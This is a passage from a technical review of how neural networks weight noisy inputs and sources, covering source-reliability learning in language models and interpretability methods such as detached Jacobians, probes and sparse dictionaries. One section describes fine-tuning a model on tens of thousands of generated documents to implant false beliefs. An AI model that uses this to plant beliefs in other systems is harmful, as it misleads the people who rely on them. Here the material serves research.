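Switching produces larger errors than blending, however. With the two thermometers, blending at 0.8 and 0.2 gives an error variance of 0.8. Using the first thermometer on a random 80 per cent of days and the second on the rest gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, which is worse than the variance of 1 from always using the first. So when a model gives numerical answers, researchers should look at the distribution of individual answers as well as the fitted weighting.

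These low image weightings do not contradict the high ones that Barua and colleagues found in Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V, because the models, tasks and standards of comparison differ. Barua and colleagues compare an image's influence with its influence when shown alone, whereas Xie and Alanwar compare it with the influence that the image's accuracy justifies. A model that is underconfident about images could therefore give them a high weighting by the first standard and still underuse them by the second.

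Xie and Alanwar also tested prior knowledge as a source, using photographs of objects in the wrong colour, such as a purple banana. They asked the models for the colour of either "the banana" or "the object" in a marked box. Naming the object made the models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the colour shown. In five of the six models, the relative effect grew as the researchers drained colour from the photograph, as expected if prior knowledge counts for more when the evidence is weak. But a Bayesian formula built from the models' own answers predicted probabilities that were wrong by up to 0.32 for objects with no usual colour, where the prior should not matter.

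### What the fit leaves open about mechanism

In behavioural modelling, researchers fit an equation to a system's answers and test whether it predicts new ones. This can establish which weighting a model applies but, like a set of Jacobians, it does not determine the model's internal steps. One model might evaluate the passage and the image separately and add the results in its last layers, while another might mix them from the first layer and compute a single preference. Attention layers allow either, and both could satisfy the weighted sum.

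The weighted sum also leaves out the most adaptive part of the calculation, because it does not explain how blur reduces e_V. The model might detect that the image is blurred and rely on it less, or it might find fewer details that support an answer. Questions that are still easy to answer from a blurred image would help to distinguish these possibilities. For example, a heavily blurred photograph of a clear sky is still blue, so if blur sharply reduced the evidence for "blue", the model would probably be responding to the blur itself. A similar test for text could keep the word "gray" and replace the words around it.

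### What the fit leaves open about training

Barua and colleagues estimate the weightings from behaviour and have no theory that predicts them. The ratio of text weighting to image weighting was lower in a larger version of Gemma3 (0.80 to 0.90 with 12 billion parameters) and of Qwen2.5-VL (0.97 to 1.03 with 7 billion), but hardly changed with size in Qwen3.5. Finding the cause would require changing the training and measuring the weightings again.

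Xie and Alanwar tried this with a robot policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They had noticed that one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, used instructions differently depending on its training tasks. In one set of simulated tasks, the scene was always the same, so only the instruction identified the task. When the researchers replaced the instruction with one for another task, the policy carried out the new task in 97 per cent of trials. In another set, the arrangement of objects also identified the task, and the policy followed the new instruction in at most 1 per cent of trials. Another policy, π0.5, followed it in 28 per cent, so redundancy in the training data does not always lead a policy to ignore instructions.

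The two sets of tasks differ in other ways too, so the researchers created the redundancy themselves. They added a coloured square to the corner of every training image in the first set, with a different colour for each task, and fine-tuned a policy on these images. The square's colour identified the task as well as the instruction did. They also trained a control policy on the same images without the squares.

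The squares had almost no effect on the policy's behaviour. When the square and the instruction conflicted, the policy followed the instruction in 92 per cent of trials, compared with 93 per cent for the control. When the instruction was unreadable, it carried out the task indicated by the square in 7 to 8 per cent of trials, compared with 3 to 6 per cent for the control.

Xie and Alanwar suggest that the policy had already learned to use instructions before fine-tuning, so learning to use the squares could do little to reduce the training error. If so, how a network weighs its sources depends on the order in which it learns to use them as well as on their reliability. But the squares may also have been hard to learn from, since fine-tuning was limited to 15,005 steps and small adjustments to the parameters. Fine-tuning another policy with the squares and blank instructions would show whether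 it could learn to use the squares.

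## Language models that learn which sources to believe

In most of the cases so far, reliability affected how a trained network weighted parts of one input. It can also affect how much a network learns from a document during training. A language model learns by predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) of its training text, so it can learn to reproduce false sentences as well as true ones. But it could still rely on some of those sentences more than others when it answers questions. In *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found that their models answered questions as if a statement were true more often when the statement had a label that had earlier accompanied true ones. They later renamed the effect implicit meta-learning.

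### Tags, aliases and two stages of training

The experiment uses 4,000 famous people and six questions about each, such as when they were born and what they did. The researchers replaced most of the names with aliases, which are random strings of five characters. Each definition links an alias to a person and starts with one of two tags. The tags are also random strings, so the model cannot use anything it already knows about words like "define" or "true".

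Suppose the tags are "qwerty" and "plomsk". In the first stage, "qwerty" definitions always agree with the questions. The model trains on "qwerty mivot Cleopatra", where mivot is an alias for Cleopatra, and on a question about when mivot was born, with the answer "1st century BC". "Plomsk" definitions always disagree with the questions. One might link the alias lurep to Socrates, while the questions about lurep describe Marie Curie. A definition and its questions never appear in the same text, so the model can connect them only through its parameters.

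In the second stage, the model trains only on new definitions, such as "qwerty sabin Darwin" and "plomsk dokel Newton". No training question mentions sabin or dokel, so only the tags suggest which definition to rely on. In the test that follows, an answer to a question such as what sabin did is correct if it is true of Darwin, and an answer about dokel is correct if it is true of Newton.

| Share of people | Definition | Questions in training | Stage |
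|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Reliable tag, right person | Yes | First |
| 25% | Unreliable tag, wrong person | Yes | First |
| 10% | None | Yes | First |
| 10% | None | Yes, with the real name | First |
| 10% | Reliable tag | No | Second |
| 10% | Unreliable tag | No | Second |
| 10% | None | No | Neither |

The groups without definitions are controls. The last one shows the model's rate of correct guesses, which is well above zero because some questions, such as those about gender, have few possible answers.

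### How much the tags matter

The main experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a publicly available model with 2.8 billion parameters, and averaged results over 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases. After the first stage, the model answered new questions about an alias better when the alias had a correct definition than when it had none. Wrong definitions made its answers slightly worse, so it had absorbed those to some extent too.

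After the second stage, the model answered questions more accurately about aliases with the reliable tag. The gap was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. They plot these accuracies but don't state them in the text, so the effect is clearer than its size. The training losses for the two kinds of definition were practically the same, so the model had learned to reproduce both equally well, even though it used them differently.

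Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested imperfect tags. In a share α of cases, the reliable tag came with a correct definition and the unreliable tag with a wrong one. At α = 0.5, the tags contained no information about which definitions were correct, and the model treated them alike. As α rose, the model favored definitions with the reliable tag more strongly. At α = 0.95, it absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct definitions with the unreliable tag, even though its training questions contradicted the wrong definitions.

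*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a related experiment with numerical results. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. The descriptions were attributed to two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about every chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions without a source, which matched those from one of the two. The model then had to describe the other 20.

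| Share of unsourced descriptions matching TechNews | Answers matching TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews is right three times out of four, always repeating its description gives the most correct answers, and GPT-3 nearly always did this. But GPT-3 may have memorised both descriptions equally well and learned only which to repeat when no source is named. It also only had to recall a chatbot's task, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

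### Model size and training settings

Among the GPT-Neo models that Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested, only the larger ones showed the effect, and only the largest showed it on a harder dataset about books and films. Llama2-7B also showed it. Results were mixed for T5-3B, which has a separate encoder for its input.

Training on everything in a single stage produced about as strong an effect as training in two stages. Word order mattered more, because on questions that asked for a name, the effect appeared only when the name came last in the definition, as in "tag, alias, name" and "alias, tag, name". This fits the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Other researchers discovered it at about the same time.

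Larger batches weakened the effect. It practically disappeared with about 16,000 examples per batch, which was nearly the whole dataset, but accuracy also fell on every group of questions.

The effect doesn't require pretraining. The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on aliases for the numbers 0 to 99, with questions about whether an alias's number was in a list of eight. Over 50 runs, the effect was weak but statistically significant. With more training questions per alias, the model could reach 99 per cent accuracy on new questions, and correct definitions then stopped making a difference. A definition seems to matter only when the model can't learn everything from the questions alone, as Xie and Alanwar also suspected about their coloured squares.

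### The same effect with images

For the image version, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a convolutional network with 28.6 million parameters. An alias is a 3 × 3 grid of handwritten digits that stands for a grid of nine labels. In a definition, the network receives the digits and has to output all nine labels. A row of black and white squares at the top of the image serves as the tag. In a question, a border marks one digit, and the network has to output only that digit's label.

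The network answered questions about grids more accurately when the grids' definitions had the reliable pattern. This effect required at least 50 aliases and grew with their number. The effect therefore does not depend on language or transformers, although the task is as artificial as the text task.

### Meanings of tags and retrieval of facts

One possible explanation is that the model learns to read the reliable tag as "is" and the unreliable one as "is not". *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, 2024) objects that this doesn't explain why a tag's meaning would change what the model learns from a definition. In a test that ran only the second stage, with "is" and "is not" as the tags, the model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked for names, but not when asked about attributes such as nationality.

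*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the effect as a form of inference, in which the model arrives at the hypothesis about its sources that best explains the rest of its training data. This interpretation describes the result of training but not how the updates produce it.

The model might instead store both kinds of definition but learn to retrieve only the reliable ones when it answers. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an alias's tag from the model's internal activity during a question. The probes succeeded when the alias came before the tag but failed for the standard word order, even though the effect was present. So the model probably doesn't look up the tag while answering, though a linear probe could miss information in a more complicated format.

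### Gradient alignment

The remaining explanation concerns the training steps themselves. Let g_D be the gradient of the loss on a definition and g_Q the gradient of the loss on a question about the same alias. A small step of size η on the definition changes the question's loss by about

−η g_D·g_Q.

If the definition's gradient g_D is (2, 0), the question's gradient g_Q is (1, 1) and the learning rate η is 0.1, one training step on the definition lowers the question's loss by about 0.2. If g_Q is (0, 1) instead, the loss hardly changes. Training on a definition therefore helps with a question only to the extent that their gradients point in similar directions.

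Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this alignment after the first stage, using definitions and questions that the model had not yet trained on. The gradients were more aligned for definitions with the reliable tag, as measured by both their dot product g_D·g_Q and their cosine. The squared distance between the gradients was no smaller for these definitions, or even larger, probably because their gradients were longer. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 and a squared distance of 2, whereas (3, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71 but a squared distance of 5.

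The measurement shows that, after the first stage, the model was already set to learn more from one tag than from the other. But a larger product g_D·g_Q means little more than that a small step on the definition improves the answers more, so the alignment nearly restates the effect. Explaining the effect also requires knowing why the first stage produced this alignment.

The researchers suggest that training in small batches favours alignment. Suppose two batches have gradients g₁ and g₂. The model computes the second gradient only after taking the first step, by which time it has changed to about g₂ − ηH₂g₁, where H₂ is the matrix of second derivatives of the second batch's loss. Averaged over both orders, the two steps equal one step on both batches together plus

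(η²/2)∇(g₁·g₂).

This extra term moves the parameters towards values where the gradients agree. With an unreliable tag, agreement would worsen the model's answers to the training questions, so minimizing the loss works against it. The effect is weaker with large batches, which fits this account, but accuracy fell everywhere, so the researchers do not regard the result as conclusive.

Alignment can also be an explicit goal of training, whereas in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments nothing in the loss rewarded alignment on new definitions. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) trains a model so that one gradient step on a document helps it answer questions about that document. According to the paper, an ordinary step mainly teaches a model to reproduce the wording.

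### A two-number example

A toy model shows how alignment and storage could be two descriptions of the same change. Suppose the model has two numbers for each alias, a and b. Its answers to questions depend only on a, while its prediction after a tag is sa + b, where s is a setting for that tag from the first stage. In the second stage, both numbers start at zero, and gradient descent adjusts them until the prediction is 1. It changes a and b in the ratio s to 1, so it ends at

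a = s/(1 + s²).

When s is 1 for the reliable tag and 0.2 for the unreliable one, a ends at 0.50 for the reliable tag and 0.19 for the unreliable one. The model reproduces both definitions perfectly, but the definition with the reliable tag affects its answers 2.6 times as much. The cosine between the gradients of the definition and the question is 0.71 for the reliable tag and 0.20 for the unreliable one. The model can produce these answers without any record of the tag, which is consistent with the failure of the probes.

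Ordinary training could also produce these settings. Suppose the questions have already fixed a. If a fraction p of a tag's definitions match a and the rest are unrelated to it, the best prediction of a definition from a alone has s = p. At α = 0.5, both tags get the same setting and the gap disappears, as in the experiment. At α = 0.9, the settings are 0.9 and 0.1, and a new definition raises a to 0.50 or 0.10. In this example, the model learns how reliable a tag is without small batches, because it has to predict the definitions as well as the answers.

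This is only a conjecture, and one result counts against its simplest form. When a definition contradicted the questions, the model never named the person the questions described, so the questions may not have created a full link between alias and person. One could test the conjecture by teaching a model new aliases through questions alone after the first stage. If the conjecture is right, the correct name should become more probable after the reliable tag than after the unreliable one.

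### Credible-looking documents in fine-tuning

Real documents have authors, institutions and a style of writing instead of random tags. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these features matter when a model learns false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F rather than 350 °F. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents per claim. The model usually applied the claims in related tasks and defended them in debates, except for claims that contradicted basic knowledge.

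The researchers then rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. This made no difference to how far the model adopted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered some scores, but that edit also made the documents more generic. It mattered much more whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly. The prior probability the model gave to a claim also mattered, explaining nearly 60 per cent of the variation on most measures.

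The effect did not appear in this more realistic setting, but this was not a direct replication. Every document supported the same claim, and famous institutions had no better record than unknown ones in the fine-tuning data. The number of documents may also have hidden a difference. If a source is right 60 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, its statement adds ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to the log-odds, compared with 2.20 for a source that is right 90 per cent of the time. Six independent statements from the weaker source therefore outweigh one from the stronger. With thousands of documents, credibility would hardly matter even to an ideal reader who took them to be independent. Repeating the experiment with a few hundred documents, some of which contradict others, would be a more sensitive test.

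### What pretraining teaches about sources

Pretraining usually does little to help a model track sources. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, points out that models train on mixed documents without information about their origin, and rarely see several documents on one subject together. Any ability to tell sources apart must therefore rest mainly on superficial features of style. The paper finds that language models have difficulty choosing between sources.

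One possible remedy is to label each document. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the web address in front of the text, which speeds up learning and lets users steer the finished model with an address. It also tests addresses scrambled into codes and concludes that the labels mainly group documents by source. A meaningless code can therefore work as a label, like the random tags above, but grouping documents by source does not identify which ones are accurate.

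Training with labels can also make a model worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short passage, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial languages. *Beyond URLs* (2025) also tested putting the label after the text, so that the model has to learn to predict it. If the label is a quality score, this trains the model to judge quality from the text itself.

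Language models learn to prefer some sources to others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models contradictory statements from invented sources. The models preferred statements from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's statement could reverse the preference. An ideal reader would treat six independent reports as more evidence than one, but would not give extra weight to six copies of the same report.

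Telling a model how reliable a source is doesn't ensure that the model uses this information correctly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) told models that a predictor was right with probability p on four-option questions, and otherwise chose at random among the three wrong options. By Bayes' rule, its prediction should multiply the odds of the named option against any other by 3p/(1 − p). This factor is 1 at p = 25 per cent, so the prediction should have no effect, and 0 at p = 0, which rules the option out. The two models tested, Gemma and Qwen, moved substantially towards the named option in both cases.

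### A good record or the usual signs of one

A model might favour a source because the source's statements have proved correct, or because it looks like sources that are usually correct. The random tags separate these possibilities in the first stage, since the model can learn how reliable a new random string is only from the training data. In the second stage, however, the tag itself is a surface feature. The model absorbs any statement that carries it, even one that nothing in the data supports. At α = 0.95, the tag even outweighed direct evidence about individual definitions.

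The record also measures agreement with other training data, which can be wrong. If the questions had repeated a popular myth, the model would have learned to treat the tag on documents that shared the myth as the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could mislead models in this way.

The studies of realistic documents mostly vary how sources look or what a prompt says about them, rather than how accurate the sources have been. A better test would make style and accuracy conflict. One could fine-tune a model on plainly written documents that later questions confirm and on technical, official-looking documents that later questions contradict, then add new documents of both kinds. If the model absorbed more from the new plain documents, it would have learned from the sources' past accuracy despite their style. Reversing which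 kind is accurate would then show how quickly the model can revise what it had learned about each kind. Influence methods, which estimate how much a training document contributed to an answer, could show whether the new documents were responsible for the model's answers. No study covered here has run this experiment.

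## Methods for finding how a network sets its weighting

For most of the networks discussed so far, researchers know more about which weighting the network applies than about how it computes it or why training produced it. To study the how and why, they have read an algorithm from a linear transformer's parameters, replaced a denoiser with a solvable formula, generated images from channel averages, and fitted equations to a model's answers. Other methods could explain more, but researchers developed most of them for other purposes and have rarely applied them to an adaptive filter.

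### A denoiser with a known gate

A toy denoiser whose workings we know makes it easier to see what each method can find. Its input consists of two readings. The first, y, is a signal of power 4 plus noise. The second, n, comes from a covered sensor that receives no signal, so it contains only noise of the same strength. The denoiser squares n to get a noise estimate, v = n², then computes a gate

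g = 4/(4 + v)

and outputs gy. The gate is the usual shrinkage factor, with v in place of the noise variance. To keep the arithmetic short, let n always be plus or minus the true standard deviation, so that v is exact. When y = 5 and n = 1, the gate is 0.8 and the output is 4. When n = 6, the gate is 0.1 and the output is 0.5.

A method that answered the second question would find the noise estimate v, the gate g and the link between them.

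### Holding the gate fixed

At y = 5 and n = 1, the Jacobian is (0.8, −1.6). The first entry is the weighting of y. The second is nonzero because raising n raises the noise estimate, which lowers the gate g. Multiplying the Jacobian by the input gives 0.8 × 5 − 1.6 × 1 = 2.4, but the output is 4. If we treat g as a constant when differentiating, we get (0.8, 0), and multiplying this by the input gives exactly 4.

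In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) did the same with language models of up to 70 billion parameters. Golden froze the models' nonlinear steps (the softmax in the attention layers, the gates in other layers, and normalisation) at the values they took for one prompt, and differentiated the rest. The resulting "detached Jacobian" has one matrix for each token of the prompt. Multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision, whereas the ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce it.

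Each matrix had only a few large singular values. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading patterns corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". In a pilot test, Golden computed a matrix from a phrase about the Golden Gate and used it to alter how a Qwen 3 model completed "Here is a painting of the". The model answered with the Golden Gate Bridge.

The detached Jacobian therefore gives a weighting for networks where Euler's identity fails, but it does not show how the network set that weighting. In the toy denoiser, n determines the gate, yet its entry in the detached Jacobian is zero. Similarly, a word that makes a language model rely less on a source might act mainly by changing the attention weightings, and the detached matrices would not show this. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) has the same limitation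 because it approximates a model's Jacobian by ignoring how attention depends on the input.

As with Euler's identity, matching the output exactly guarantees only the total, not each input's share. Even if we freeze only factors that the network really multiplies, we may be able to choose which ones. The gated layers in Llama 3 compute a × sigmoid(a) × b, where a and b are weighted sums of the input and the sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1. If a = 2 and b = 3, the result is 5.28. Golden freezes a × sigmoid(a), which gives b a weighting of 1.76. Freezing sigmoid(a) and b instead gives a weighting of 2.64 to a, and also matches the output exactly.

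Subtracting the detached Jacobian from the ordinary one recovers some of the missing information. In the toy example, the difference is (0, −1.6). This is the effect of the changing gate alone, and it correctly points to n. In a language model given contradictory sources, the subtraction could show which words affect the answer by changing the weighting of other words. Golden does not report this comparison but notes that the detached Jacobian changes greatly a short distance from the original input, so the weighting must depend strongly on the input.

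### How fast the filter changes

Second derivatives measure how the Jacobian changes. The derivative of the gate with respect to n is −0.32 at n = 1, so raising n to 1.1 lowers the weighting of y from 0.80 to 0.77. The gate's derivative with respect to y is zero. These derivatives identify n as the input that sets the weighting. They don't reveal the steps of the calculation, because they would be the same if the denoiser looked up the gate in a table instead of squaring n and dividing.

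We can also compare second derivatives with an ideal. For a single value with Gaussian noise of known σ, the result of Manor and Michaeli on higher derivatives becomes

f″(y) = E[(x − f(y))³ | y]/σ⁴.

The numerator measures how lopsided the remaining uncertainty is. If the clean value is ±1, σ = 1 and the reading is 2, the numerator is −0.14, so the slope falls at a rate of 0.14. If signal and noise are both Gaussian, the uncertainty is symmetric and the ideal filter does not change with the reading. *Moments Matter* (2025) derives a similar result for Poisson noise, where the denoiser has to estimate the logarithm of the clean signal.

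Trained denoisers may be far from this ideal, because training does not directly fit their second derivatives. It does not directly fit their Jacobians either, and Hen and colleagues found errors in those. Computing every second derivative would also take a lot of computation, since a denoiser for 80 × 80 images has 6,400³, or about 262 billion, of them. Measuring how a few rows of the Jacobian change in a few chosen directions would take much less.

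In a rectifier network, the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, because the Jacobian changes only when a rectifier switches on or off. Inputs that share the same switch settings form a linear region, and the number of regions near an input indicates how often the Jacobian changes there.

Humayun, Amara and colleagues (2025), in *What Secrets Do Your Manifolds Hold?*, use this density as a substitute for second derivatives in image generators. Counting the regions exactly takes too much computation, so they count the rectifiers that switch within a small neighbourhood along a limited number of directions. The measure is only approximate for networks with smoother units. They relate it to the quality and diversity of generated images and to memorisation, not to how the networks weight noisy evidence.

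Every switch also counts equally, whether a pixel's weighting falls from 0.80 to 0.79 at the boundary or from 0.80 to 0.10. In a large network, a high density could therefore reflect many negligible changes. Studying an adaptive filter would also require measuring how much the Jacobian changes at each boundary.

### Jacobians averaged over many inputs

Averaging the Jacobian over a dataset can show which inputs matter overall, but positive and negative values can cancel and hide an effect. Suppose y is 5 or −5 and n is 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The Jacobian is (0.8, −1.6) when the signs of y and n agree and (0.8, 1.6) when they differ, so the average is (0.8, 0), and n seems irrelevant.

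The average gradient outer product (AGOP) avoids this cancellation. As *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) defines it, for N inputs,

AGOP = (1/N) Σ J(xᵢ)ᵀJ(xᵢ).

For the toy denoiser, the AGOP is a 2 × 2 matrix with 0.64 and 2.56 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It correctly shows that the output is more sensitive to n than to y. But it does not show that n acts through a gate, because the function 0.8|y| + 1.6|n| has the same AGOP on these inputs and never multiplies y by anything that depends on n.

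Researchers took an interest in the AGOP because it might help explain why training produces certain features. *Breaking Data Symmetry* describes earlier work in which Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that a network's AGOP correlates strongly with the covariance matrix of its parameters throughout training. They used this finding to build a learning method, the recursive feature machine, which fits a model to the data, computes the model's AGOP, rescales the inputs by a power of that matrix (commonly the square root), and fits again. If the first fit had the AGOP above, the square root would have 0.8 and 1.6 on its diagonal, so n would count twice as much as y when the next fit compared two inputs.

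The theory of this method is now fairly strong. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that the AGOP can find the relevant input directions even when the first fit captures mainly the simplest part of the target. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error in the learned features at every round for a linear version of the method. The bound is proportional to √(d/N), where d is the dimension and N is the number of samples, so quadrupling the data halves it.

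The link to ordinary networks is weaker. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) trained rectifier networks on targets that depend on only a few input directions. Between 83 and 90 per cent of the AGOP lay in those directions, compared with 29 to 50 per cent of the parameters' squared size. These shares would be equal if the parameters' covariance were proportional to the AGOP. The experiment did not test other powers of the AGOP, but *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) constructs a case in which the AGOP and the trained parameters are almost uncorrelated.

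Adaptive filters are also hard to study with the AGOP, because it is one matrix for all inputs and a recursive feature machine rescales every input in the same way. Computing a separate AGOP at each noise level would be more informative. In the toy example, the entry for y would be the square of the gate, falling from 0.64 at σ = 1 to 0.01 at σ = 6. In one practical use of the AGOP, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) takes the matrix's eigenvectors as directions for concepts inside a model.

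### Probes for a noise estimate

The methods above treat the network as a function of its input, whereas a probe predicts a quantity such as the noise level from the network's internal activity. In the toy denoiser, a probe applied to v would recover the noise variance exactly. It would do equally well on a second unit that also computed n² but affected nothing later in the network, so it would not show which unit the network uses. A flexible probe might also compute the estimate itself, as the small noise estimator of Kadkhodaie and colleagues did, so researchers often restrict probes to weighted sums.

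The clearest result of this kind in an image generator comes from *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026), a paper mainly about keeping very deep networks stable during training. Its 400-layer transformer removes noise from compressed images without receiving the noise level. At every depth tested, a linear probe predicted that level almost perfectly from the average activity of the image tokens. The probe also eliminated nearly all the error left by predictions from simple statistics of the input.

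However, the early layers of an untrained network with random parameters also carried much of the information about the noise level. Stronger noise changes the size and spread of the input, and even random layers pass some of that on. The effect of training is clearer in the text tokens, which contain no image. In the trained network, their average activity also predicted the noise level after a few layers, so the network had moved the information there from the image. The paper reports no experiment that changes this signal to see whether the filters depend on it.

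What a probe is trained to predict also matters. *The Noise-Transmission Burden of Diffusion Network* (2026) trained probes at each layer to recover the noise pattern itself in a network whose task is to output that pattern. That network must carry the pattern to its last layer whether or not it uses the strength of the noise to choose its filters.

### Replacing an internal activation

An intervention tests whether the network uses a signal. We record the noise estimate v = 36 from a run with strong noise and insert it into a run with y = 5 and n = 1. If v controls the gate, the weighting of y should fall from 0.8 to 0.1 and the output from 4 to 0.5, even though the input has not changed. Inserting v = 12 should give a weighting of 0.25. Changing the unused copy of n² would have no effect. Repeating the test with other values of v would show how the filter depends on the noise estimate,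 which is a large part of the answer to the second question.

A trained network could store any number that rises or falls with the noise, instead of the variance itself. The closest real counterpart to the toy denoiser is the small network that Sun and colleagues trained jointly with a denoiser. They point out that its output may not be the noise level, because training did not require it to be. We can avoid this problem by inserting a value recorded from another image, because we do not need to know its units. Their design would suit this intervention because the signal passes through a known connection.

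The two noise levels should be far apart. Manor and Michaeli ran a denoiser trained for σ = 50 on images with σ = 47.5 and 52.5, and the uncertainty estimates hardly changed.

Interventions can fail when the network computes the same quantity more than once. If the toy denoiser averaged two copies of v and we replaced only one, the average would be 18.5 and the weighting would be 0.18 instead of 0.1. We would then underestimate the role of the noise estimate. Rulli and colleagues ran into this problem when they changed an early layer of their text models.

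The experiment by Rulli and colleagues is still the best example of the method. Within most layers, a single direction accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance between the average states for different stages of filling. Changing the state in only the two leading directions had much the same effect on the model's confidence as the full replacement, while an equally large change outside those directions had no consistent effect. This narrows the signal down to a small part of the model's activity, but they did not find which components compute it. They also measured the model's confidence rather than how much each visible word counted, so the experiment does not show a change in weighting.

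### Sparse dictionaries

Researchers have to find a signal before they can replace it, and it may be spread over many units. Suppose two hidden units in the toy denoiser have activities v + y and v − y, where v is the noise estimate. Each activity mixes v with y, but the pair can be written as v × (1, 1) + y × (1, −1). A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of such directions and describes each internal state with a few of them. If it found (1, 1), researchers could change v without changing y.

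Sparse autoencoders are not well suited to finding a noise estimate. They work best for features that are absent from most inputs, such as butterflies or bridges, but every noisy image has a noise level. The dictionary might split the estimate into separate features for weak, medium and strong noise, or fail to represent it at all.

In *SharedSAE* (October 2026), Lei and Yao trained the most extensive dictionary so far for an image generator. This single dictionary of 10,240 features covers four blocks of SDXL 1.0, a text-to-image model, across all 50 denoising steps. Each description uses at most 20 features and explains about 60 per cent of the variance in what the blocks add to the image's internal state. Earlier methods needed a separate dictionary for each block or covered all the denoising steps in only one block.

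With a shared dictionary, Lei and Yao could follow the same features through the network. As denoising proceeds, the features for a concept become relatively less active in the early block and more active in later ones. Lei and Yao also removed concepts by subtracting the corresponding features. A detector had found nudity in 139 generated images, and after the removal it found nudity in only one of them. Suppressing the features for a horse sometimes produced a person with much the same outline in its place, so the features for different concepts are not fully separate.

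These tests concern the content of images, not how the model weights noisy evidence, and several choices that help with content would hide a noise estimate. SDXL receives the current step as an input, and so does the autoencoder, through a term added just before it selects the active features. That term is meant to absorb differences between steps, which could include the noise estimate. When Lei and Yao search for a concept's features, they also exclude any feature active for more than 90 per cent of prompts, and a feature for the noise level could well be active for all of them. To study how a network weights evidence, it would be better to train the autoencoder on a blind denoiser and leave out the step term.

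We would then have to measure the feature's effect on the weighting, rather than on the output. Lei and Yao derive how a small change in a feature affects the output by multiplying the feature's direction by the Jacobian of the remaining layers. In the toy example, at y = 5 and v = 1, the output falls by 0.8 per unit of v. Measuring the effect on the weighting requires a second derivative, and the weighting falls by 0.16 per unit of v. The difference matters because a feature could add content without changing the filters, as the UNet's channels do.

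### Comparing checkpoints

We can apply these methods to checkpoints to see why training produced a gate. Suppose the toy denoiser learns its gate as 1/(1 + cv), with c starting at 0, and half of its training inputs have σ = 1 and half have σ = 6. The best c is 0.25, which gives the gate above.

| c | Weighting at σ = 1 | Weighting at σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
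| 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The checkpoints show that the denoiser learns to suppress strong noise before it adjusts much for weak noise. To find out why, we can split the gradient by noise level. At c = 0, inputs with strong noise contribute more than 99.9 per cent of the gradient, because their errors are much larger. One could do the same at each checkpoint of a real denoiser and test whether the split gradients predict how its filters change next.

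A network could also develop an internal estimate before making good use of it. In the experiments of *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, the loss settled at 10 to 36 times the value obtained by restricting the first layer to the relevant directions and refitting the output layer. The first layer had therefore learned more than was apparent from the loss. A study of a denoiser should track the noise estimate with a probe and the filters with the Jacobian, since one may appear well before the other.

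Existing comparisons of checkpoints mostly address other questions. Humayun and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on a dinosaur-shaped set of points and compared linear regions and Jacobians close to the data with those farther away. The differences grew between training steps 23 and 125,000. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) found that linear regions in classifiers become denser around the boundary between classes and sparser away from it. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) connects the low density of regions near the data to robustness against small input changes designed to cause errors. If denoisers behaved similarly, their filters would become more stable around typical images late in training, but a denoiser has no class boundary for the regions to concentrate around.

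### Tracing the gate to training examples

Influence estimates ask how a trained network would differ if one training example had been missing. With a single parameter c at the minimum of the loss, removing an example shifts c by about

G/(NH),

where G is that example's gradient, N is the number of examples and H is the average second derivative of the loss. For the toy denoiser, H is about 7.2. Take an example with a clean value of 5, y = 5 and n = 1. The denoiser outputs 4, which is too low, and G is 6.4. With 1,000 training examples, removing this one would raise c by 0.0009 and lower the weighting at σ = 1 from 0.8 to 0.7994. So the method could identify the training images that make a denoiser keep more or less of a certain pattern.

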